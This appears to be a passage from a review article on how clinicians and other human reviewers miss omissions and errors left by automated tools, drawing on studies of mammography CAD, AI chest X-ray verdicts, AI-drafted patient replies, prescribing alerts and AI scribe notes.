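A reviewer checking for completeness also needs a rule for when to stop, and Wolfe suggests that people may use one from foraging. Someone picking blueberries does best by leaving a bush once it yields fewer berries than the average for the field, because they don't need every berry. A reviewer who followed this rule would stop checking a record once they seemed unlikely to find anything more, even if it still contained a serious omission.

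In most of these experiments, the searchers found the first target themselves. Entries supplied by a tool may not have the same effect, although Kunar reports that misses rose sharply when CAD marked the wrong place on a mammogram or marked nothing.

### What a partial list does to memory and judgement

Clinicians sometimes check a draft against memory instead of a source, as the physicians in the study by Taylor and colleagues typically did. Reading the draft first could make the rest of the visit harder to recall.

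The evidence for this comes from experiments on *part-list cuing*. People study a list, and some of them later see a few of its items as hints while they try to recall the rest. *Self-paced part-list cuing* reports that those given hints often recall fewer of the remaining items than people who get none, and that the effect has proved very robust. According to *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing*, researchers have found it in general knowledge as well as in memory for particular events. It might therefore affect a pharmacist trying to think which drugs a patient with heart failure would normally take, as well as a physician trying to remember what the patient said.

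Other kinds of hint improve recall. People remember more of a list of, say, animals and tools if they see the category names. An empty "Allergies" heading might therefore jog a physician's memory, even if the sentences elsewhere in the draft make recall harder. A draft note is also connected text about a real conversation, so one remark in it may remind the physician of the next. It is not yet known whether draft clinical notes help or hinder recall overall, and the word-list experiments can't settle the question.

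A partial list can also distort people's sense of how much it covers. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this in *Fault Trees* (1978), using a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each. Other participants saw a diagram with three of the six branches removed. The instructions told everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

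If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved the share of the removed branches into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report what they did instead:

| Participants and branches removed | "Other" with the full diagram | "Other" if fully adjusted | "Other" as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
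| Students; battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Car mechanics; starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students moved only about a sixth of the missing share into "other" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged starting failures of any kind less likely.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share, more than twice as much as the students who saw the same shortened diagram, though there were only 29 mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about the subject adjusted better but still not fully. Expertise helps, but experienced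 mechanics still judged a diagram with half its branches missing to be far more complete than it was.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* found that the error arose mainly because causes absent from the diagram did not readily come to mind. It was also sometimes unclear which branch a cause belonged to. The paper varied the credibility of the cover story to test whether participants had trusted the researchers to draw a sensible diagram, and found that credibility did not explain the error. Estimating percentages is different from searching a record, but a reviewer makes a similar judgement when deciding whether a list looks complete enough to stop.

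### What happens when the tool improves

A tool with better recall leaves fewer omissions, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of them because they are rarer. The table below applies the miss rates from the 2005 luggage experiment to the invented hospital, with its 1,000 records and 1,000 medication changes. It assumes that a reviewer searches every record and that no record has more than one omission.

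| Tool's recall | Omissions before review | Share the reviewer misses | Omissions caught | Omissions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 465 | 35 |
| 90% | 100 | 16% | 84 | 16 |
| 99% | 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |

At these rates, the better tool is still safer, but raising recall from 90% to 99% cuts the tool's omissions tenfold and the omissions left after review only about fivefold.

Improving the tool could do harm if reviewers stopped searching. Suppose a tool with 80% recall misses 200 of 1,000 items, and a reviewer catches 80% of those omissions, leaving 40. If recall rises to 95% and the reviewer stops looking, all 50 remaining omissions get through. The better tool would do worse only if the reviewer's catch rate fell below 20%. Players of the baggage game came close to that, catching 27%, but the items they were looking for were far rarer than one in 20.

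Reviewers could understandably give up looking for omissions. With a recall of 99%, the reviewer in the table finds one omission in every 143 records. Reviewers also get no feedback about the omissions they miss, so omissions will seem even rarer to them than they are.

If reviewers used to add 84 items per 1,000 records and now add seven, the review log would not show why. The tool's recall may have risen from 90% to 99%, or it may still be 90%, with reviewers now catching 7% of the omissions instead of 84%.

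All of this is inferred from laboratory work. The miss rates come from volunteers looking at pictures, whereas clinicians reading text can use other information, such as their knowledge of what a discharge record normally contains. An effect in the same direction is plausible for clinicians, but the percentages in the table are only illustrative.

### Evidence that the difference can be small

In one study, physicians reviewing drafted replies to patients' messages caught omissions about as often as errors in the text. So clinicians don't always do worse with omissions, and the six-to-one ratio from small language models is a poor guide to how clinicians will perform.

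The physicians' task may have made omissions unusually easy to find. A patient's message is short and lists much of what a good reply must cover, so the reviewer can check the draft against it point by point. This is closer to verification than to an open search. A reviewer working from a 200-page record has no such list.

Equal catch rates can also mean that people are bad at verification. A reviewer can detect a false but plausible statement only by looking it up, and Roberts and colleagues note that users often don't follow the links provided for this. Wrong entries can also be rare. In the original invented example, with a recall of 80%, only 2% of the entries are wrong, while as many as a fifth of the records have an omission. If rarity were all that mattered, the reviewer would miss a larger share of the wrong entries than of the omissions. But a reviewer who checks the whole list will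 at least see every wrong entry, even if they may accept some too readily.

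## How marks from a tool change what radiologists find

Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms has been on sale since 1998, and researchers have studied how well radiologists find the cancers it leaves unmarked. In several studies, readers found fewer of those cancers with the software than without it. The drop ranged from a few percentage points to about 30, but it was close to zero in one study of a fairly precise tool.

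### Compliance and reliance

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, describe experiments on automation bias in which students monitored the instruments of a simulated aircraft. Students with an automated aid did better than those without one when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong, even though the other instruments showed the correct readings and the researchers had told them those instruments were completely reliable.

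Meyer (2001) suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* that trust in a warning system has two separate parts, and *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* developed the idea. *Compliance* means acting when the system gives a warning, as when a radiologist examines a marked area or calls the patient back for tests because of it. *Reliance* means not taking precautions when the system gives no warning, as when a radiologist searches unmarked areas less carefully or treats the absence of a mark as reassurance.

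In theory, false alarms make people less likely to act on an aid's alerts (compliance), and misses make them less likely to assume all is well when the aid is silent (reliance). Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, found roughly that pattern when people flew a simulated drone with an aid that watched for faults. The theory is encouraging for a tool with few false marks and many misses, because it predicts that users will act readily on the marks and keep searching everywhere else.

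Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested an alarm of this kind on students who had to steer a cursor while watching a gauge for failures. The alarm never went off falsely but missed 32 of 40 failures. The students responded to every failure it signalled and caught 95% of those it missed. But the extra watching made them steer worse than students with a perfect alarm, and led them to report a failure in 18% of the trials in which the gauge was fine, compared with 7% with the perfect alarm.

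The researchers had told these students which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed red after every wrong answer. A radiologist may not hear about a missed cancer for months or years.

False alarms also did more damage than the theory predicts. Another group's alarm gave 32 false warnings but never missed a failure, so those students had no reason to watch the gauge while the alarm was silent. Their poor steering suggests that they watched it anyway. One explanation from Dixon and colleagues is that false alarms reduce trust in the whole system because they are so obvious and annoying. If so, users would keep trusting a tool with few false marks, and they might also trust it where it has marked nothing. The evidence is mixed. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did better on their other task when the alert gave more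 false warnings and fewer misses, as the simple theory predicts.

Experience may also encourage radiologists to rely on a tool, because it is usually right when it marks nothing. Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, ran a commercial program on 5,722 chest X-rays from a British hospital. It missed 39% of the cancers, yet 99.2% of the X-rays it left unmarked came from patients without cancer, largely because 98.4% of all the X-rays did. A radiologist who took an unmarked X-ray to mean no cancer would be right about 99 times in 100 and would rarely see evidence of the program's misses.

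### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues followed a British trial in which 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without CAD. That trial found no significant effect on how many cancers the readers caught. It contained too few CAD misses to show how readers responded to them, so Alberdi's team assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 with cancer. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly and missed the other 20. In 11 of those it had marked only the wrong places, and in nine it had marked nothing.

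Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the new set with the marks available. They called back only 52% of the patients with cancer, which was so low that the team wondered whether the images were simply too difficult. It therefore showed the same images, without marks, to 19 other readers. The share of correct decisions was:

| Cases | With CAD (20 readers) | Without CAD (19 readers) |
|---|---|---|
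| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with false marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, unmarked (18) | 94% | 88% |

The images were difficult, since even readers without CAD caught fewer than half of the unmarked cancers. Readers with CAD caught fewer than half as many as readers without it. Experienced readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Excluding those six raised the detection rates for unmarked cancers to 33% with CAD and 54% without, still a gap of 21 points.

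The team could not randomise the readers, because it planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The group with CAD included more radiologists (12 of 20, against six of 19), so a lack of qualifications doesn't explain its poor results. But it also did 9 points worse on the cancers that CAD had marked correctly. That difference was not statistically significant, but it may reflect a general difference between the groups. Subtracting it would leave a loss of 16 points on unmarked cancers and only 4 on wrongly marked ones. The evidence that a missing mark does harm is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a misplaced one does.

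The readers' earlier experience probably made the effect larger. In each set of the original trial, at most 13 of the 60 cases had no marks, and only one or two of those were cancers. In the new set, 27 had no marks and nine of those were cancers. A reader who had learned that an unmarked case was usually normal was now relying on an outdated lesson. (The paper puts the software's specificity on the new set at 27%, which would mean marks on most normal cases. Its own table shows no marks on 18 of the 30, or 60%.)

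Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire. Four of them thought that CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the original trial, although the proportion had roughly doubled. Five found the marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. Users may well prefer a tool that makes fewer false marks, even when it misses two-thirds of the cancers.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways in which a missing mark could lead to a missed cancer. Readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and dismissed it because it was unmarked. The software's label warned against dismissing findings for this reason, but observers in another study saw readers doing it. Readers may also have postponed judgement on doubtful cases because they expected the marks to decide them, in which case a missing mark could have affected their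 decision without their consciously changing their minds.

Relying on CAD also helped readers with the unmarked normal cases. They judged 94% of these correctly with CAD and 88% without it, so fewer healthy women would have come back for tests.

### The same readers with and without marks

The original trial allows a fairer comparison, because each of its 50 readers judged every case with and without the tool, in random order. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) went back to the paper forms on which the readers had drawn what they saw. They left out the most obvious cancers, which every reader had caught, and compared the remaining 45 cases area by area.

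When readers used CAD, they were 1.6 percentage points more likely to mark a cancerous area that the software had marked correctly, and 4.7 points less likely to mark one it had missed. The software had marked 48 of these areas and missed 34, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out and the trial found no average effect.

The 4.7-point loss is much smaller than the 25-point loss in the follow-up study. It is probably the better guide to that software in an ordinary mix of cases, because the follow-up used an unusual set of images and two different groups of readers. But both studies found a loss, and other researchers have too. Alberdi and colleagues' chapter describes a study by Taplin and colleagues in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice. With CAD, they found more of the visible cancers that it marked and fewer of those that it didn't.

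The forms also showed that in about 13.5% of the correct decisions to call back a patient with cancer, the reader had marked a harmless area and not the cancer. This happened equally often with and without CAD, so it doesn't explain the effect of the marks. But studies that count only call-backs, as the 2004 study did, overstate how many cancers readers saw.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, used the same trial to examine which readers CAD helped. They scored each reader's ability without CAD as sensitivity + specificity − 1, so guessing would score 0 and perfect reading would score 1. They also grouped the cancers by how many readers had missed them without CAD.

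| Readers and cancers | Caught without CAD | Change with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 44 weaker readers, 45 easier cancers | 90% | +1.6 points (0.3 to 2.8) |
| 6 strongest readers, 15 harder cancers | 40% | −14.5 points (−25.7 to −3.4) |

The strongest readers had more to lose because the software correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the harder ones, so it gave no help on most of the cancers that needed an expert. In absolute numbers, though, the weaker readers gained more than the strongest lost, with about 32 more correct decisions among nearly 2,000, against 13 fewer among 89.

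These results are exploratory, because the team chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. A group of six readers selected for high scores will include some who had a lucky session and would have done worse the second time anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues considered this *regression to the mean* an unlikely explanation, but their argument is not very convincing because it rests on a correlation that narrowly missed statistical significance. The area-by-area analysis is less vulnerable to this problem because it scored readers on their sessions with and without CAD combined, and it again showed signs of harm among the most effective 10% to 20%.

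An experiment by Galletta and colleagues with spelling and grammar software, cited in Alberdi and colleagues' chapter, offers a parallel. Errors that the software failed to flag hurt skilled users more than less skilled ones. Having the best clinicians review a tool's output may therefore not protect against its omissions, because they too may search less when they have the tool.

### When AI calls a cancer normal

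Some newer tools give a verdict on the whole image, so when they miss a cancer, they may explicitly label the image "normal". Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested the effect of such verdicts using made-up AI results. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half showing lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. The made-up results were wrong for 12 images, including four cancers labelled normal.

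Without AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of those four cancers. With it, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the results:

| Session | Missed cancers among the four |
|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% |
| AI verdict, kept in the patient's file | 33.0% |
| AI verdict, deleted afterwards | 26.7% |
| AI verdict kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% |

The box seems to have helped even on images that the AI called normal, where it never appeared. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved radiologists effort on the other images, leaving more for the ones without boxes. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may also have helped. The difference between keeping and deleting the verdict was not statistically significant for missed cancers.

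The study analysed only five radiologists, so each percentage comes from a statistical model of 20 decisions. The 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 16.0% for the first figure and from 21.5% to 46.9% for the second. The data are good evidence that a false "normal" can mislead radiologists about cancers they would otherwise catch, but they give little indication of how often it would. When the sham AI was right, the same radiologists did better with it than without it.

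Experienced mammogram readers showed a similar loss in one study. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 10 readers from the British breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience. When the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers also looked at the images with cancer less often and for less time.

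The eye movements seem to support the idea that readers search less when AI finds nothing. But Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that correct AI suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images. If those suggestions included correct all-clears, reduced searching can't be the whole explanation, because readers cannot tell a correct all-clear from a false one in advance. Perhaps readers began each search as usual but spent less time on a doubtful area once they knew the AI had not flagged it. False alarms from the AI did much less harm than false all-clears, and readers' specificity remained good.

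Experience protected readers better in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which AI suggested a category of suspicion for each mammogram. AuntMinnie reported that when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists chose the right category 45.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced ones. All groups scored about 80% when the suggestion was correct. A wrong category gives an expert something specific to disagree with, but a missing mark does not, which may be why skill did not protect the strongest readers in the CAD trial.

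### Gains on marked cancers and losses on unmarked ones

A tool can make readers worse at finding what it misses and still help them find more cancers overall:

- net change in sensitivity = (share of cancers marked × gain on those) − (share missed × loss on those)

AI missed 14% of breast cancers in a study described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). If readers' sensitivity for those cancers fell by 32 percentage points, as it did in the study by Taib and colleagues, overall sensitivity would fall by about 4.5 points. A gain of just over 5 points on the other 86% would offset that loss. This calculation combines two unrelated studies, so it only illustrates how a modest benefit on many cancers can outweigh a large loss on a few.

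Some current tools appear to produce a net benefit. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a study, published a week after the one by Taib and colleagues, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. Another researcher, Gommers, told RSNA that AI marks had improved both accuracy and efficiency by directing radiologists to the most relevant areas. Gommers acknowledged the danger of over-reliance but considered it fairly low because AI can perform as well as radiologists.

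That argument concerns how often the AI is wrong. An average improvement doesn't show whether radiologists catch its mistakes. In the study of AI misses, radiologists judged 62% of the missed cancers to be actionable, so a reader searching normally would have had a chance of catching many of them. Someone deciding whether to buy a tool can reasonably look at the net effect, but whoever designs the review needs to know how often radiologists catch what the AI misses, because a better review could still find some of those cancers.

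The older software often produced no net benefit. Alberdi and colleagues' chapter cites a study by Fenton and colleagues of more than 200,000 patients at 43 American screening centres, in which the use of CAD led to more call-backs and biopsies but a negligible improvement in cancer detection.

### What happens with a more precise tool

The evidence from the British trial and its follow-up comes from software whose marks were mostly false. When nearly every image has marks, an image without any stands out, and readers may take that as a sign that it is normal. A precise tool leaves most images unmarked, so an unmarked image stands out less. But its users also see fewer false marks, which gives them less reason to distrust it. It is hard to predict which effect matters more.

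*Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* (Ueda, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) tested a tool whose output was closer to being accurate but incomplete. Cancer was present on 78% of the chest X-rays on which the tool reported it, and the tool found 66% of the cancers. Nine radiologists and nine general physicians each read 312 X-rays and drew boxes around anything suspicious before seeing the tool's output. Their average sensitivity then rose from 49% to 60%, with no increase in false alarms.

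The paper also counts how often the output changed a reader's mind:

| Reader's first decision | Tool's output | Readers who changed their decision |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | Found it | 117 of 217 (54%) |
| Found a cancer | Missed it | 1 of 37 (3%) |
| Made a false mark on a normal image | No mark | 53 of 163 (33%) |
| Left a normal image unmarked | False mark | 35 of 190 (18%) |

When the tool had marked nothing, readers withdrew a third of their false findings but only one of their 37 correct ones. They may have dropped the findings they were least sure of, which were mostly the false ones. They evidently did not treat the absence of a mark as a general sign that nothing was wrong.

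This result is less reassuring than it looks. The readers had to commit to an answer before seeing the marks, which probably protected them, but many clinicians will see a tool's output first. The readers also knew that the marks were coming, so they may have searched less carefully from the start, and the study had no separate session without the tool that could have revealed this. The 20 cancers that the tool missed were also very hard to see. The 18 readers found them in 37 of 360 chances, or about 10%, so there were few correct findings to abandon.

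The three studies that compared readers with and without a tool on the cancers it missed gave very different results from this one:

| Study | Kind of tool | Found without the tool | Found with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues, unmarked cancers | Older CAD, mostly false marks | 46% | 21% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Sham AI, 84% of "abnormal" verdicts correct | 97% | 67% to 79% |
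| Taib and colleagues | AI suggestions on mammograms | 71% | 39% |
| Ueda and colleagues | AI, 78% of positive results correct | 10% | 10% |

The pattern more likely depends on whether readers had already recorded their own findings and on how much they could have found. Precision alone doesn't explain it, since the sham AI was slightly more precise than the tool that did almost no harm.

Both precision figures also depend on how common cancer was in the test. It was present in half of the X-rays Bernstein and colleagues used and 19% of those Ueda and colleagues used, but in only 1.6% of the patients Maiter and colleagues studied. At a rate of 1.6%, the tool Ueda and colleagues tested would be right about only 21% of the X-rays it flagged, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity. A tool that looks precise in a reader study may therefore produce mostly false alarms in a clinic, and its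 users may come to treat it much as readers treated the older software.

### Findings the tool was never meant to mark

AI tools miss some findings because they were not designed to detect them. The program that Maiter and colleagues tested looks for lung nodules less than 30 mm across. Of the cancers it missed, 22 were visible on the X-ray, but only about three of those appeared as nodules. Most were larger masses, and others appeared as a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung or persistent consolidation (an area of lung that has filled with fluid or tissue).

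A mass more than 30 mm across is usually easier to see than a nodule, but the program did not mark the masses because its developers had not trained it to find them. Only 5.6% of its positive results turned out to be cancer. The radiologists never saw its output, so the study can't show whether the absence of a mark would have led them to overlook the masses. A large mass should be hard to miss, but a reader who took "no nodule" to mean "no cancer" would be using the program to rule out cancer, which it was not built to do. A warning about the tool's limits might help if the reader remembers it while looking at an unmarked image.

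## What clinicians catch in drafted notes, messages and prescriptions

Clinicians also miss a lot when they review text. In two experiments that planted omissions and wrong statements in documents, reviewers missed both kinds of error about equally often. They missed roughly two-thirds of the planted errors in one experiment and just over a third in the other.

### Replies to patients' messages

Biro and colleagues followed their audit of AI scribes with an experiment on patient messages, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 messages and edited them before "sending". *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, describes serious faults in four of the drafts. Two contained an error in the text, either a mistyped drug name or out-of-date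 advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two lacked an urgent warning. One did not address signs of a possible blood clot, and the other treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal properly with each fault, according to the clinical reference service epocrates. They caught the DKA omission least often, with only five physicians (25%) flagging it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, so about 13 physicians must have missed each of the other three faults. This puts the catch rate at about 35% for the blood clot omission and for each of the two errors in the text.

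The difference between 25% and 35% is two of the 20 physicians, and with a sample that small, a catch rate of 35% has a 95% interval from 18% to 57%. More physicians would narrow the interval, but the comparison would still rest on two omissions and two errors, any of which may have been unusually easy or hard to catch. Some physicians may have recognised the mistyped drug and not bothered to correct it. To spot the vaccination error, physicians had to know current guidance, which they could not get from the patient's message.

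The DKA draft also gave a wrong explanation in addition to leaving out the right one, so a physician could have caught the problem by disagreeing with the text. A reply that left out the cause entirely might have got past even more physicians. The study is therefore weak evidence that people catch omissions as readily as errors, though it is much better evidence that they can be bad at catching both.

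Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each fault, so at least four must have edited each draft without fixing its fault. This is another reason to distrust edit counts as a measure of review.

In real clinics, physicians may send fewer drafts untouched. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), researchers who analysed 146,000 portal conversations concluded that physicians may spend longer correcting drafts than writing the replies themselves. A physician who wants to save time therefore has to read the drafts quickly.

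After the experiment, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, 75% called them safe to use and 70% called them accurate. Only one physician had corrected all four faults, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent a faulty one.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That may be part of the explanation, but four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty. In the luggage experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed only 16% of targets when 10% of images contained one. Rarity alone seems unlikely to explain a miss rate of two-thirds. Biro and colleagues also suggest that a plausible answer makes it harder to think of a different one, which fits the DKA draft better. Some of the physicians might also have missed the diagnosis without a draft, but the study can't show how many because every message came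 with one.

### Prescriptions that trigger no alert

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 study by Lyell and colleagues, compared prescribing with and without automated warnings. The team asked 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine invented patients using simulated software. Each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software warned about the dangerous medicine. For another three, it did no checking, and the students knew this. For the remaining three, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one.

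| What the software did | Students prescribed the dangerous medicine | Students dropped a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Warned correctly | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Did no checking | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Missed the danger and gave a false warning | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Without the software, the students caught about half of the dangerous prescriptions. With it, they caught fewer than a quarter of the ones it missed. This drop of 29 percentage points is close to the one Taib and colleagues found when AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram was clear. Rarity can't explain the drop, because every list contained a dangerous medicine.

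The amount students had to check also made little difference. When the software failed, they missed the danger in 79% of the short scenarios, which listed three medicines, and 75% of the long ones, which listed eight and gave a longer patient history.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of a missing alert, because the failing software always gave a false alert as well. Students may have dealt with the false alert, concluded that they had found the problem, and looked no further, much as a radiologist who has found one abnormality can overlook a second. Software that gave no alert at all might have done less harm, but it might also have done more, since the mammogram readers in the follow-up study by Alberdi and colleagues lost more accuracy on unmarked cancers than on wrongly marked ones.

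Students could open a standard drug reference from the prescribing screens and from any alert. The instructions said that alerts were sometimes wrong and that students should always double-check them against the reference. The study's main outcomes were prescribing decisions rather than use of the reference, but every student included had opened it at least once. This is because the software interrupted students with a dose calculation while they were viewing drug information in a third of the scenarios, and the researchers excluded cases in which no interruption occurred.

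| Scenarios with an interruption | Opened the reference | Of those, prescribed the dangerous medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No checking by the software | 84 of 120 | 46 (55%) |
| Software missed the danger and gave a false warning | 116 of 120 | 92 (79%) |

When the software failed, nearly every student looked something up, and most of them still missed the danger. Many were probably reading about the medicine named in the warning, since the warning linked directly to that entry. Checking the warning this way could not reveal a danger the software had missed. It did not work especially well for judging the warning itself either, since 69 of the 116 went on to drop the safe medicine. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people looked at all the relevant information and followed the automation anyway, an effect called "looking but not seeing".

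These findings don't mean that prescribers would be better off without alerts. If students relied on the software equally, whatever its quality, software that caught more than about 41% of dangerous prescriptions would leave fewer in place than no software. Software that caught 80% would leave 22% in place, compared with 49% for unaided students. The calculation ignores the safe medicines that false warnings cause people to drop. It is also based on students with an average age of 24, only seven of whom had trained on an electronic prescribing system. Experienced prescribers may catch more.

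### Omissions that a reader can see in the document

Reviewers did considerably better in Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*. The team planted errors in Chinese emergency radiology reports and had 12 radiologists proofread 100 reports, half of them with errors. The errors included 12 omissions and eight insertions of wrong words or phrases. Adding up the paper's results for each reader gives:

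| Readers | Omissions found | Wrong insertions found |
|---|---|---|
| Four senior radiologists | 36 of 48 (75%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Four attending radiologists | 32 of 48 (67%) | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Four residents | 21 of 48 (44%) | 13 of 32 (41%) |
| All 12 | 89 of 144 (62%) | 60 of 96 (63%) |

Again there was almost no difference between the two kinds of error. Individual radiologists found between 42% and 92% of the omissions, and experience helped with both kinds. (The text of the paper gives 25% for one resident's omissions, but its table shows five of 12, or 42%.)

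These omissions were easier to find than most of those a clinical tool makes. Some were missing words or phrases, such as the "no" in "no fracture". In others, the conclusion left out a finding described in the body of the report. A reader could notice either kind by comparing parts of the report, without seeing the scan. Proofreading would not have revealed a finding missing from both the body and the conclusion.

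The radiologists missed 38% of the omissions even though their only task was to find errors and they averaged between 109 and 193 seconds on each report. A clinician with a full inbox is unlikely to spend that long proofreading a draft.

In their paper on LLM judges, Fox and colleagues collected every published figure they could find for how often people detect planted or known errors. The figures ranged from about 25% to 92%, including about 50% in the summarisation study by Bedi and colleagues. Fox and colleagues attribute the higher figures to easier tasks. None of the studies tested whether people notice when a fact is missing from one part of a note but still appears in another. Such omissions may be common, because about a third of the facts that Fox and colleagues traced through clean consultation notes appeared in more than one place.

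### When clinicians find fewer errors than software does

When nobody has planted the errors, a reviewer who reports few may be careless, or the notes may be good.

In a 2026 study, Bergman and colleagues compared AI-written and clinician-written notes for 385 simulated consultations in five countries. They all have ties to the vendor of the AI scribe they tested. According to the scribe census by Fox and colleagues, clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

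The clinicians found no fault in at least three-quarters of the notes that the automated reviewer flagged. Either they missed errors in those notes or the reviewer flagged notes that were acceptable, and both may have happened. Some notes may also contain errors that neither found.

A stricter standard could easily produce a gap of this size. Fox and colleagues describe a study by another vendor's research team, Vachhani and colleagues, which scored the same notes under two rules. The team flagged 35.2% of the notes when it counted clinically reasonable inferences as errors and 9.1% when it allowed them. That ratio of nearly four to one is the same as in the study by Bergman and colleagues, even though no reviewer had missed anything.

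But clinicians also miss errors they would consider genuine. The two clinicians who checked samples from the census accepted as genuine even the suspected errors that its reviewing models had rejected. Clinicians who accept an error once somebody points it out, but don't report it unprompted, probably didn't see it, unless they were agreeing with whatever they were shown.

Both explanations probably apply, but the two percentages don't show how much each contributes. Bergman and colleagues could find out by giving the clinicians the notes they had passed but the automated reviewer had flagged, mixed with notes that neither had flagged, and asking about specific passages in each. Even with that answer, the percentages would tell us little about how reviewers handle missing items, because neither separates omissions from wrong entries.

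Clinicians can disagree about which omissions matter even when the omissions are pointed out to them. Lin and colleagues showed two board-certified clinicians 250 possible omissions, ten from each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but both agreed on only 71. A reviewer's apparent catch rate can therefore depend heavily on which clinician decides what the summary should have included.

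### Reviewers who were at the consultation

The reviewers in these experiments worked from documents about patients they had not treated, whereas a physician who signs an AI scribe's note has usually just seen the patient. According to Fox and colleagues, a scribe that summarises a consultation does not count as a medical device in Great Britain because a clinician is expected to review the summary.

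Someone who was in the room can supply information that no document contains. In one consultation about chest pain in the census, the recording missed the patient's answer to a question about allergies, and the scribe's note listed an aspirin allergy. A reviewer with the transcript could see that nothing supported the entry, but only someone who had heard the answer would know what the note should say. This could matter a great deal, because aspirin is a treatment for a suspected heart attack. The same applies to anything the physician saw but nobody described aloud, such as a rash or the label on a medicine bottle.

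Physicians also know what they concluded. In another consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note recorded the advice that followed and left out the diagnosis. An outside reviewer would have to read the transcript to find the missing diagnosis, whereas the clinician only has to check the note for the diagnosis they remember making.

Physicians who could supply a missing fact from memory might still not notice that it is missing. One who remembers that the patient can't take penicillin may read the note as if it included that fact, but the next doctor, who has only the note, will not know. This is a guess about how people read their own notes.

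Clinicians' memory of a visit also fades. A review of research on scribes, described in Medical Economics (2026), includes anecdotal reports of clinicians who don't recognise their own notes or don't remember the patient at the next visit. If these reports are accurate, a physician who signs a batch of notes later in the week may be little better than an outsider at noticing what is missing, and may not have the transcript that an outsider would use.

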